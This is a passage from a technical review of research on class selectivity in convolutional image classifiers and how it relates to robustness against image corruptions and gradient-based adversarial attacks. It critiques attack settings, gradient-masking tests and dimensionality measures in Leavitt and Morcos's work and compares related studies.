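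It would still be unclear whether selectivity itself affects robustness. If the penalty acts as a general regularizer, networks that fit their training images less closely may also be less sensitive to noise and blur. Adding a constant to a unit's activations, which lowers its measured selectivity without removing class information, might also improve robustness. If fog weakens the unit's input, a unit that is well above zero for most images will respond a little less, whereas one that is barely above zero may switch off completely.

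### Hard photographs that nobody altered

Leavitt and Morcos also used ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. They tested on the 2,957 images from the 74 classes that also appear in Tiny ImageNet. Changing α had no effect on accuracy.

So whatever helps less selective networks handle noise and blur doesn't seem to help with objects in unusual poses or settings. But the test would have missed a modest benefit, because accuracy on such images is generally very low. Random guessing among the 74 classes would give 1.35 percent. If a network got 2 percent right, the same relative gain as on corrupted images would mean only 15 more correctly classified photographs.

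### How the attacks work

An attacker with access to the network can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, rather than with each weight as in training, and then change the pixels to increase the loss. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, called the budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and images store them in steps of 1/255, so people tend to write budgets as fractions such as 8/255.

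The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here x is the original image, and ∇ₓ loss contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it raises a pixel value by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise.

Such small changes can fool a network because they all push the loss the same way. A Tiny ImageNet image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, and each value affects it by the same amount g. FGSM then raises the loss by 12,288 × ε × g. If each value moved up or down by ε at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about √12,288 × ε × g, or 111 × ε × g. The attack is over a hundred times as effective as random noise of the same size, so a network can be robust to noise and still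 fail under attack.

FGSM is a weak attack, however. It relies on the gradient at the original image, which may point in the wrong direction a short distance away, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that one step of fixed size fails to explore most of the allowed changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

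xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ loss at xₜ))

The step size is η, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Many versions also start from a random point within the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, has separate settings for the random start, the budget, the step size and the number of steps. A user can therefore choose a large budget but a step size too small to reach its limit in the chosen number of steps.

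### Results under attack

Under both attacks, the order of the networks reversed. More selective networks kept more of their accuracy, and less selective networks were more vulnerable than ordinary ones. (One sentence in the revised paper has this backwards, but the abstract and the figure captions agree that selectivity goes with robustness to attack.)

Differences in clean accuracy are less of a worry for adversarial images than for corrupted ones. Highly selective networks start out less accurate, so if they get more attacked images right, they must lose fewer correct answers to the attack. But a network can also resist attack simply by responding weakly to its input. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer to every image can't be made to change it. The most convincing evidence would therefore come from small values of α, where clean accuracy has barely changed.

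### How far did the attack reach?

Leavitt and Morcos ran PGD with a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, and a step size of 0.0001. The largest number of steps they mention is 40. Even if every step moves a pixel in the same direction, 40 steps move it by only 0.004, about 1/255, and reaching the budget would take about 627 steps.

The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, but the scale doesn't affect the main problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack changes each by at most 1/255. If the images were first divided by their standard deviation, as is common, the same step would be an even smaller change to the original image. In both cases the attack covers about 6 percent of its budget, as long as the step and the budget use the same scale.

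Others have run into this problem. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that some standard step sizes left their attacks well short of the budget. They worked out a rule for choosing a step size that is large enough, by treating the steps as a random walk:

η = 2ε / (√T · z)

T is the number of steps, and z depends on how many pixel values the image has, because with more values, the one that drifts furthest will drift further. For a Tiny ImageNet image, z is about 3.8. The rule is approximate, and the factor of 2 is a safety margin. For 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, the rule gives a step size of about 0.005, roughly 50 times the one Leavitt and Morcos used.

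More recent attacks use even larger steps. The attack in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The table shows all three choices for a budget of 16/255.

| Source of the settings | Step size | Steps | Furthest a pixel could move without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Morcos | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.004 (6 percent of the budget) |
| Godfrey and colleagues | 0.005 | 40 | 0.21 (over 3 times the budget) |
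| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.016 | 20 | 0.31 (5 times the budget) |

It helps if an attack can travel several times the budget, because it can then cross to the other side of the allowed region if its first direction is poor.

If PGD started from the original image, Leavitt and Morcos's attack never reached its budget, so the number of steps determined how far the pixels could move. Testing with more steps then meant testing larger changes, up to about 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. With fewer than 20 steps, no pixel would move by even half that amount, so saving the attacked image to such a file would restore the original. A random start would make the total change larger, but only a small part of the change would be adversarial, and the rest would be noise.

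The PGD results are still evidence that more selective networks are less sensitive to *very small* changes, because all the networks faced the same attack and tiny adversarial changes can cause many errors in a network that hasn't been trained to resist them. The results don't show that more selective networks are more robust at 16/255. At larger budgets, the ranking could reverse, or every network's accuracy could drop to nearly zero, making the difference unimportant.

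FGSM doesn't have this problem, because its single step uses the whole perturbation budget. The same networks are more robust under both FGSM and PGD, but a weak attack and a badly tuned one can give matching results that are both misleading about robustness.

### Do selective networks hide their gradients?

Both attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail when the gradient is uninformative, even if harmful changes to the image exist. This is called gradient masking, and many proposed defences have turned out to rely on it.

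A positive α may cause gradient masking, because it pushes most of a unit's responses towards zero, where the ReLU blocks the gradient. An attacker following the gradient then can't tell that a slightly larger change would activate an inactive unit. Very small steps make this worse, because they may never go far enough to activate the unit and reveal the useful direction.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for gradient masking with a transfer attack. They computed adversarial images on ordinary networks (α = 0) and tested the regularized networks on them. These images don't depend on the selective networks' gradients, so masking can't protect those networks. For the stronger perturbations, more selective networks still made fewer errors than less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that masking doesn't fully account for the robustness of selective networks.

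This is reasonable evidence that masking isn't the whole explanation, but the test has a weakness. Adversarial images transfer best between networks that have learned similar features. If a strong reward for selectivity changes a network more than a penalty does, images made to attack the ordinary network will fool the rewarded network less often, and it will look robust for that reason alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends making the images on a substitute as similar as possible to the network being tested. Leavitt and Morcos could do this by computing the attack on one network and testing it on another trained with the same α from a different random seed.

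### What a current evaluation would require

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance because most published defences had failed soon after publication, usually because the original tests were too weak. They stress that it applies to scientific studies of worst-case robustness as well as to security. A few of their checks would settle most of the doubts about selective networks:

- Double the number of steps and confirm that the attack doesn't become more successful. With a step size of 0.0001, going from 40 to 80 steps doubles how far pixels can move, so this check would very likely fail.
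- Plot accuracy against the budget, and extend the plot until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it never does, something is wrong with the attack.
- Include attacks that don't use gradients. If these succeed where gradient-based attacks fail, the network is probably masking its gradients.
- Adapt the attack to the network. For selective networks, this could mean replacing ReLUs with leaky ReLUs while computing the gradient, so that silent units still pass some of it back.

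FGSM and PGD don't count as two independent attacks in this sense, since both follow the sign of the same gradient. These checks were not unusual when Leavitt and Morcos did their work. For example, *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that, against its proposed defence, iterative attacks work better than single-step ones, gradient-based attacks work better than gradient-free ones, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size always succeed.

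Evaluators now also rely less on choosing a good step size by hand. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, from twice the budget down to a hundredth of it. With every step size, the attack tended to get stuck before finding the most harmful change. For a budget of 16/255, the smallest step size would be 0.0006, which is six times Leavitt and Morcos's.

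Croce and Hein's alternative, APGD, adjusts the step size as it goes. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), the first step is twice the budget, and the attack halves the step size at set checkpoints if it has stopped making progress. APGD is part of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. The obvious way to repeat the experiment would be to run AutoAttack on networks trained at different values of α, over a range of budgets. This would take more computation than 40 steps of PGD but wouldn't be a large project for networks of this size. Some networks need a more thorough search, which may take thousands of PGD steps according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

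### Does training for robustness change selectivity?

Leavitt and Morcos changed networks' selectivity and measured their robustness. They also did the reverse, training networks to be robust and measuring their selectivity.

To make networks robust to corruptions, they trained them with AugMix, which randomly distorts each image in several ways, mixes the results and rewards the network for giving similar answers to the different versions. AugMix lowered mean selectivity by about as much as an α of −0.1 to −0.2 does. To make networks robust to attacks, they used adversarial training, which runs PGD on the training images and trains the network on the altered versions. This raised selectivity, and more steps of PGD raised it further. They concluded that the causal relationship between selectivity and robustness runs in both directions.

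These results fit the earlier ones, but they don't show that AugMix improves robustness by lowering selectivity. AugMix changes many things about a network. For example, it could make early layers less sensitive to fine texture, which could separately improve robustness and lower selectivity.

The size of the change also gives some reason to doubt that AugMix works mainly by lowering selectivity. AugMix lowers selectivity only as much as a very mild penalty does. If it improves accuracy on corrupted images by much more than that penalty, most of its benefit must come from something else. One could test this by training with AugMix and a small positive α, chosen to keep mean selectivity at its usual level. If the benefit comes mainly from lower selectivity, most of the gain in robustness should disappear.

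In the adversarial training experiment, Leavitt and Morcos used the same PGD settings for training as for testing, so the networks learned from images whose pixels the attack had changed by at most about 1/255. Researchers usually train with much larger changes, typically 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and selectivity might affect robustness differently with changes that large.

Adversarial training also produced dead units, and more steps produced more of them. Leavitt and Morcos again left dead units out of the average, and selectivity then rose steadily with the number of steps. But leaving them out can raise the average even if no unit becomes more selective. Suppose half of a network's units have an index of 0.2 and the other half 0.5, for a mean of 0.35. If only the less selective half die, the mean of the remaining units is 0.5. One could check whether this happened by comparing the indices the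 dead units had before they died with those the surviving units had at the same point.

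## Can dimensionality explain the opposite effects on robustness?

Dimensionality alone probably can't explain the opposite effects. Leavitt and Morcos proposed it as a link between the two kinds of robustness in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They argue that a less selective network represents images in more dimensions, and its units respond more consistently to small changes in the image, so an attacker has more ways to change the network's answer. Their results fit this explanation, but the quantities they measured all change together with α. When other researchers lowered dimensionality by other means, robustness to attacks and to noise mostly moved in the same direction.

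### How to count a layer's dimensions

Each image is a point in a layer's activation space, but the points may occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. For example, if two units always respond identically, the second doesn't add a dimension.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Leavitt and Morcos defined dimensionality as the number of these directions needed to reach 95 percent of the variance, divided by the total number of directions. Suppose a layer has four units, and its principal components account for 60, 32, 5 and 3 percent of the variance. The first two reach 92 percent and the first three reach 97, so the dimensionality is 3/4. With a 90 percent threshold, it would be 2/4. *On the relationship between class selectivity,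 dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the shorter first version of the work, used 90 percent. The later version reports similar results for 90, 95 and 99 percent.

PCA only finds straight directions, so it can overestimate the dimensionality of a curved set. Points on a circle need two principal components, although a single number (the angle) is enough to locate each one. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also estimated intrinsic dimension, using each point's distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a given distance grows as that distance to the power d, which implies

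P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t⁻ᵈ

On a curve (d = 1), half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. The proportion falls to a quarter on a flat sheet (d = 2) and to about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. One can therefore estimate d from the observed ratios of the two distances. This estimate gave qualitatively similar results to PCA.

### Less selective networks use more dimensions

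On clean images, networks with lower selectivity had higher-dimensional representations. This held in every layer of ResNet-20, but only up to about the ninth layer of ResNet-18.

The relationship between selectivity and dimensionality isn't mathematically necessary. Ten units that each respond to a different one of ten classes are perfectly selective and their activity spans nine dimensions, while ten units that all track brightness aren't selective and their activity spans only one. The networks could therefore have shown the opposite pattern, so the pattern they did show is evidence of how the regularizer changes them.

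Leavitt and Morcos then measured the dimensionality of the *change* in activations that a perturbation causes. They ran each image through the network with and without the perturbation, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and applied the same measures to the differences. They did this for every type and severity of corruption, and for attacks generated with 40 steps of PGD.

Corruptions and attacks both caused higher-dimensional changes in activations in less selective networks. The changes caused by corruptions had more dimensions than the clean activations, and attacks raised the dimensionality of early layers much more than corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks target the directions a network uses to tell classes apart, and that less selective networks have more of these directions.

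A simpler reason to expect attacks to cause higher-dimensional changes is that an attack computes a different perturbation for each image, while many corruptions apply the same rule to every image. For example, brightening all images by the same amount shifts a first-layer unit's summed input equally for all of them (unless pixel values hit their upper limit). A constant shift has no variance across images, so it adds no dimensions until the ReLU and later layers make it differ between images. One could test this explanation with random noise of the same size as the attack, drawn separately for each image. If the noise caused equally high-dimensional changes, the high dimensionality would come from varying the perturbation between images rather than from targeting the network's weaknesses.

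The measure also doesn't count how many units a perturbation affects, although Leavitt and Morcos describe it that way. If a perturbation shifts all 64 units of a layer in fixed proportions, the change has one dimension. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the differences either, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the shares of variance unchanged. This matters because Leavitt and Morcos's PGD attack changed pixels far less than most corruptions do.

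Even the size of the change in a hidden layer only roughly predicts how many errors it causes. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) measured how far attacks moved images in the second-to-last layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits. Under the strongest FGSM attack tested, one form of adversarial training cut this movement from 0.414 to 0.300 (relative to the typical distance between two images), but the network still lost 72 points of accuracy, compared with 86 for an ordinary network. Testing the idea that attacks target class-relevant directions would require measuring how much of the change lies along those directions, which Leavitt and Morcos didn't do.

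### Are less selective networks more sensitive?

Leavitt and Morcos also measured the input-output Jacobian, J, which is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value. For a Tiny ImageNet classifier, it has 200 rows and 12,288 columns. If an image changes by a small amount δ, the outputs change by approximately Jδ, so a network with a larger Jacobian reacts more strongly to small changes. In ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the norm of the Jacobian (its overall size) was larger when selectivity was lower. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that less selective networks are more vulnerable to attack because they are less stable.

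The size of the Jacobian isn't enough to show this. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles its Jacobian but doesn't change which class has the highest score. An attacker has to close the gap between the right class's score and another class's, so the Jacobian's size has to be compared with that gap. Highly selective networks are less accurate and may have smaller gaps, in which case a smaller Jacobian would protect them less than it seems to.

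A larger Jacobian also predicts the wrong result for noise. If every pixel receives independent random noise with standard deviation s, the outputs typically change by about s‖J‖, where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Less selective networks should therefore be more sensitive to faint noise as well as to attacks, yet they do better on corrupted images. Both can be true because the Jacobian describes only very small changes, and the noise in the benchmarks is much stronger. The Jacobian can therefore help explain only the results under attack.

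Leavitt and Morcos also asked how evenly this sensitivity is distributed. For each unit and each image, they computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and took its norm. They then computed the coefficient of variation across images:

CV = σ / μ

Here μ is the mean of the norms and σ is their standard deviation. A unit whose norm is 1 for each of four images has a CV of 0. A unit with norms of 0, 0, 0 and 4 has the same mean but a CV of 1.73, because only one of the four images can be changed in a way that affects it.

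Units in less selective networks had a lower CV across images. Sensitivity also varied less between units in the same layer, although less consistently in the later layers of ResNet-18. So units in less selective networks were more sensitive on average, and an attacker could influence them more reliably. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that these units take part more consistently in representing each image, which gives an attacker a larger "attack surface".

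Some of the increase in CV with selectivity follows almost directly from the ReLU, whose gradient is zero wherever its output is zero. A unit that outputs zero for most classes therefore has no sensitivity to most images, which gives it a high CV. To that extent, the CV is another measure of selectivity and not an independent explanation for robustness.

The idea of consistent participation could still explain why less selective networks handle corruption better. Suppose an output score is the average of 100 units, and a corruption moves each unit up or down by 1 at random. Most of these changes cancel, so the score typically moves by √100/100 = 0.1. If the score depends on a single unit instead, it moves by 1. An attacker who can push every unit by 1 in the same direction moves the score by 1 whether it depends on 100 units or one.

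Spreading the signal across units would protect against random changes but not coordinated ones. If this were the only effect, less selective networks should do better on corrupted images but no better or worse under attack. Something else, such as their larger gradients, would have to explain why they are more vulnerable to attack. Changes would also cancel out less for corruptions such as fog, which may shift many units in the same direction.

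### Which of these properties matters?

Selectivity, dimensionality, the Jacobian, the CV and accuracy on clean images all change together with α, so Leavitt and Morcos's experiments can't show which one affects robustness.

We can rule out without an experiment that the selectivity index of single units affects robustness *by itself*. As the example with cats and brightness showed, rotating a layer's activations can greatly change the selectivity of the individual coordinates. If we rotate them back before the next layer, the network gives the same output for every image, including corrupted and attacked ones, so its robustness is unchanged. The layer's dimensionality is also unchanged, because a rotation preserves variances and distances. So if the regularizer affects robustness, it must do so through something that such a rotation doesn't change, and dimensionality is one candidate.

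To test whether dimensionality explains the trade-off, one would have to change it while keeping selectivity fixed. For example, one could penalise high dimensionality in the early layers and adjust α until mean selectivity returned to its usual level. If Leavitt and Morcos's explanation is right, these networks should do better under attack, and if dimensionality accounts for the whole trade-off, they should also do worse on corrupted images. One could also vary α while holding dimensionality fixed and see whether the trade-off disappears.

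Another check needs no new training. The copies of a network that Leavitt and Morcos trained at the same α presumably differ slightly in dimensionality. If dimensionality affects robustness, the lower-dimensional copies should be more robust to attack than other copies with the same α. However, the differences in robustness may be too small to detect, and they could be caused by some other property that varies between copies.

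### Training for low-dimensional representations

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, lowered dimensionality directly. During training, they learned an extra matrix W whose rank they limited, so that its output could occupy only a few dimensions. They then added a term to the loss:

average of ‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²

Here a is a layer's activations for one image and b is a learned shift. The term is small only if W can reproduce the activations almost exactly, which forces the activations into a few dimensions too. Another term keeps the network from making this one small by shrinking all its activations towards zero. The network doesn't use W to make predictions, so its architecture stays the same.

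Sanyal and colleagues found that the regularizer made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 more robust to both adversarial attacks and random noise. Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 4.4 percent with ordinary training, 17.9 percent with the regularizer on one layer and 25.7 percent with it on two. With strong Gaussian noise added to a random 40 percent of pixels, the corresponding accuracies were 57.7, 75.1 and 74.1 percent. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of its value with ordinary training.

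The gains under attack are hard to measure exactly. At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 got 40.9 percent right after 7 steps and 26.7 percent after 20, so the attack was still lowering accuracy when it stopped. ResNet-50's measured accuracy under direct attack is clearly too high. With the regularizer, it got 76.6 percent right under a direct attack with a budget of 20/255, but only 20.6 percent on images computed using an ordinary network. A direct attacker could have used those same images, so the direct attack must have missed many harmful changes, which suggests gradient masking. ResNet-18 shows no sign of this, so it is the safer comparison.

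If low dimensionality caused the trade-off that Leavitt and Morcos found, low-rank training should have made the network worse on noisy images, but it made the network better. The experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Gaussian noise is only one type of corruption and Sanyal and colleagues regularized two late layers, one just before the output and one after the third of ResNet-18's four groups. Both are well past the ninth layer, where the link between selectivity and dimensionality ended.

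Another comparison by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that low dimensionality isn't enough to make a network robust. They added an explicit linear bottleneck at the same position as the regularizer, with the same limit on rank. This network was about as easy to fool as an ordinary one, and sometimes easier, while the regularized networks needed about twice as much adversarial noise to reach a 50 percent error rate. They attribute the difference to the bottleneck blocking useful gradients early in training. They didn't measure class selectivity, and Leavitt and Morcos leave open whether forcing a network into fewer dimensions makes its units more selective.

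### Making neighbouring units similar

Topographic regularization arranges a layer's units on a grid and rewards similarity between neighbours, loosely imitating the visual cortex. In *Beyond topography* (2026), Truong and Hasson tested one version that makes neighbouring units' incoming weights similar and another that makes their activations similar. In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes, with a 256-unit grid before the output layer. Clean accuracy was about 89 percent with and without the regularizers.

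They measured effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If k components share the variance equally and the rest have none, ED equals k. The ordinary network had an ED of 53. The stronger of two settings for weight similarity reduced it to 21, and this network was also more robust to attack. With budgets of up to 16/255, FGSM failed to change the predicted class for 50 percent of test images, compared with 25 percent for the ordinary network. But the test used only one highly typical image per class, and PGD might have changed many of the remaining predictions.

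Weight similarity also helped slightly with some corruptions. At the stronger setting, the network lost 0.1 to 1.3 points less accuracy than the ordinary one at all five levels of both white noise and pink noise (noise with more large-scale variation). With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, it lost more accuracy than the ordinary one at four of five levels, by up to 2.4 points. Lower dimensionality therefore came with better robustness to attacks and small, mixed effects on corrupted images, without the general loss of corruption robustness that Leavitt and Morcos found in highly selective networks.

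The results for activation similarity show that a measure of dimensionality can be misleading. ED fell to 1.0, as if all 256 units carried a single number, yet the network could still distinguish 100 classes. Most of the variance came from a signal that scaled all the units' responses up or down together. When Truong and Hasson rescaled each image's activations to the same length, ED rose to 44 at the stronger setting and 49 at the weaker one.

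PCA with a 95 percent threshold has the same weakness, since one strong shared signal can hide many weaker directions. Such a signal could explain some of the lower dimensionality in Leavitt and Morcos's selective networks. Rescaling the activations in the same way before applying PCA could test this.

Truong and Hasson also trained smaller networks, and in some of those trained on CIFAR-10, robustness and effective dimensionality both increased. They conclude that robustness need not come with lower dimensionality. Topographic regularization can also change selectivity. In the smaller networks, activation similarity produced more units good at distinguishing one class from the rest.

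### When fewer dimensions make attacks easier

Fewer dimensions can also make a network more vulnerable. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied networks in superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so changing one feature also changes others. An attacker can exploit this interference. In a small artificial task with five dimensions, raising the number of classes from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy under attack from 92.0 to 33.5 percent.

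The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how an attack works. Suppose two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). The third class lies along (1, 1) in one network and (1, −1) in the other. Moving an image from class 1 towards class 2 shifts its representation along (−1, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 1) but directly opposite to (1, −1). An attacker can therefore use the third class's features in only the second network.

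Stevinson and colleagues also put a bottleneck before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and tested the networks on both adversarial attacks and corrupted images. Their attack was better tuned than Leavitt and Morcos's. It used 50 PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, and five restarts. Narrowing the bottleneck from ten dimensions to two lowered accuracy under attack from 13.8 to 11.5 percent and accuracy on corrupted images from 77.2 to 50.2 percent. But clean accuracy also fell, from 89.1 to 57.6 percent, so both networks kept about 87 percent of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. There was no sign of a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

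| Change to the network | Where dimensionality fell | Robustness to attacks | Robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | Mainly early layers | Higher | Generally lower |
| Low-rank regularizer on ResNet-18 (Sanyal and colleagues) | Late layers | Higher | Higher (Gaussian noise only) |
| Similar weights in neighbouring units of ResNet-34 (Truong and Hasson) | Layer before the output | Higher (FGSM) | Slightly higher for white and pink noise, usually lower for salt-and-pepper noise |
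| Narrow bottleneck (Stevinson and colleagues) | Layer before the output | Slightly lower | Lower, in line with clean accuracy |

The evidence is stronger for a link between low dimensionality and robustness to attacks alone. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares published CIFAR-10 classifiers that vary widely in robustness. It estimates the dimensionality of each network's perceptual manifolds, which are roughly the sets of images that the network confidently assigns to each class. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, although they weren't trained to have them, and the same pattern appeared on ImageNet. But this is a correlation, and the dimensionality was measured in the space of images, not in a hidden layer.

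Leavitt and Morcos found the clearest effects in early layers, but none of these experiments reduced the dimensionality of early layers alone, and early layers could behave differently from late ones. So far, though, only the selectivity regularizer clearly improves one kind of robustness while worsening the other, which suggests that the trade-off depends on something the regularizer changes other than dimensionality.

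## Do other methods that change what single units respond to agree?

Other methods agree only in part. A gate that ties each unit to one or a few classes makes units more class-specific with little or no loss of accuracy, at least in the last convolutional layer, whereas a positive α lowered accuracy in every network tested. In another experiment, networks trained to avoid a reference network's unit axes were less accurate than networks trained to match them. This is compatible with the finding that low selectivity does little harm, because unit axes can matter without being class-selective.

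### Assigning units to classes with a gate

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, added a gate after the last convolutional layer. The gate is a matrix G with one row per class, one column per unit, and entries between 0 and 1. For a training image of class y, the gate multiplies each unit's feature map by that unit's entry in row y. For example, if a layer has three units and the entries for cats are 1, 0 and 0.3, then for an image of a cat the gate leaves the first unit's output unchanged, blocks the second, and reduces the third to 30 percent.

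The gate needs the image's label, which isn't available at test time. The network therefore also learns to classify without the gate, and it runs without the gate after training. The loss combines both kinds of prediction:

loss = CE(ŷ) + λ₁ CE(ŷᴳ) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is the cross-entropy, ŷ is the prediction without the gate and ŷᴳ is the prediction with it. ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all the gate's entries. The penalty d is zero until this sum exceeds a chosen limit g, and the two λs weight the added terms. The largest entry in each column must be 1, so each unit belongs fully to at least one class. Training determines which, and similar classes can share units.

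The gated prediction alone wouldn't make units class-specific, because the gate reveals the label. If the gate passes only the cat units, the output layer can predict "cat" even if those units respond to every image. Sharing weights between the gated and ungated predictions pushes units to become class-specific. In the gated runs, the output layer learns to connect each unit mainly to its own class. Without the gate, a dog unit that responds to a cat then raises the dog score, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss penalizes that response.

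Liang and colleagues trained on the gated and ungated predictions in separate epochs, because the gate blocks most units and so leaves only a weak gradient. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using the gate in one of every three. In a gated epoch, each step updates the weights and the gate together, then divides each column of G by its largest entry to bring the maximum back to 1. In the other epochs, the network trains normally.

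### What the gate did to accuracy

| Dataset | Network | Gated units | Classes | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, gated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 64 | 10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Six animals from PASCAL VOC | ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 6 | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 512 | 1,000 | 69.8% | 67.8% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the gate doesn't sacrifice accuracy. This is fair for the two smaller datasets, where the gated network classified 23 more of 10,000 test images correctly and 12 more of 1,700, gains that could easily be chance. On ImageNet, though, its accuracy was almost 2 percentage points lower, a loss of nearly 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

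The number of units per class may explain the loss. The networks had about six gated units per class on CIFAR-10, but only about one for every two classes on ImageNet. The gate's average entry on ImageNet was 0.0016, so its entries add up to about 820, less than one full unit for each of the 1,000 classes. Many classes must therefore have relied on units that belonged mainly to other classes. With so few units, a network probably does better if each one helps distinguish many classes.

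The gate made units more specific. For each unit, Liang and colleagues measured the mutual information between its activation and whether an image belonged to a given class, took the highest value over the classes, and averaged over units. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.112 to 0.160. With ten equally common classes, a perfect class detector would score the maximum, about 0.325, so the average unit went from 34 to 49 percent of the maximum.

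Removing the units that the gate had assigned to planes left the network unable to recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10 percent of its units that responded most strongly to planes. Gated training thus seems to remove some of the redundancy that makes single units look unimportant in ablation experiments.

### Why was this cheaper than a positive α?

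One likely reason is that the gate acts only on the layer just before the output layer, which leaves earlier layers free to learn general features. The selectivity regularizer, in contrast, normally acts on all hidden layers.

Location can't easily explain the whole difference, because Leavitt and Morcos found that accuracy also fell immediately when they rewarded selectivity in only the last three hidden layers. The two methods also reward different things. Both cross-entropies in the gated loss are lowest when the network classifies perfectly, and the remaining term depends only on the gate's entries, not on the units' responses. A network therefore can't lower the gated loss by guessing, whereas it can lower Leavitt and Morcos's loss that way when α is large and positive.

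The gate also constrains the network less than the regularizer does. Its penalty stops once the gate's entries are sparse enough, and ResNet-20 was trained normally for two thirds of its epochs. The regularizer keeps pushing every unit towards a class selectivity index of 1.

It is hard to judge how much less selectivity the gate requires, because Liang and colleagues didn't report the class selectivity index. Their units may have become only moderately more selective than usual, which would make the small drop in accuracy less surprising. To compare the two methods fairly, one could measure the index in a gated layer, then train an ungated network with a positive α on that layer alone, chosen so that the layer reaches the same index.

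### Locating objects and detecting attacks

A unit that responds to one class should respond mainly to the part of an image that shows that class. Liang and colleagues tested this on the six kinds of animal. They marked the region where a unit was most active and compared it with the animal's true outline. They measured overlap as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. For cats, the average overlap for single units was 0.47 with gated training and 0.38 with ordinary training. Combining all the units into one map gave a smaller difference, with an overlap of 0.40 for gated training and 0.37 for ordinary training.

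The gate may not account for the whole difference between the two networks. Both started from weights trained on ImageNet, but Liang and colleagues retrained the last two of ResNet-152's four groups of layers in the ordinary network and only the last group in the gated one. They also used a learning rate a hundred times as high in the gated epochs. Either of these training choices could affect where units respond.

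To test attack detection, a separate classifier learned to tell normal images from adversarial ones using the activations of ResNet-20's layers. With 2,000 training images per class, its error rate was lower for the gated network than for the ordinary one, falling from 4.15 to 3.84 percent for FGSM, from 4.08 to 3.25 percent for PGD, and from 6.46 to 5.87 percent for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error. Gated training also gave lower error rates with 500 and 1,000 images per class. But the gains are small and the measurements are noisy, since the ordinary network's error rate for PGD went from 5.0 to 6.2 to 4.1 percent as the training set grew.

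They also attacked the networks directly, with two methods that use only the predicted probabilities. Gated training cut one method's success rate from 14 to 2 percent and the other's from 15 to 2 percent. This agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that more selective networks resist attacks better. The support is weak, however, because such attacks can also fail when a network is so confident that small changes to the image barely affect its probabilities.

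### Matching or avoiding another network's axes

The regularizer and the gate both use class labels to define what a unit should respond to. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) used the units of another network instead. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs (a small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. An extra term in the loss pushed one layer of each network to either match or avoid the unit axes of the same layer in a reference network.

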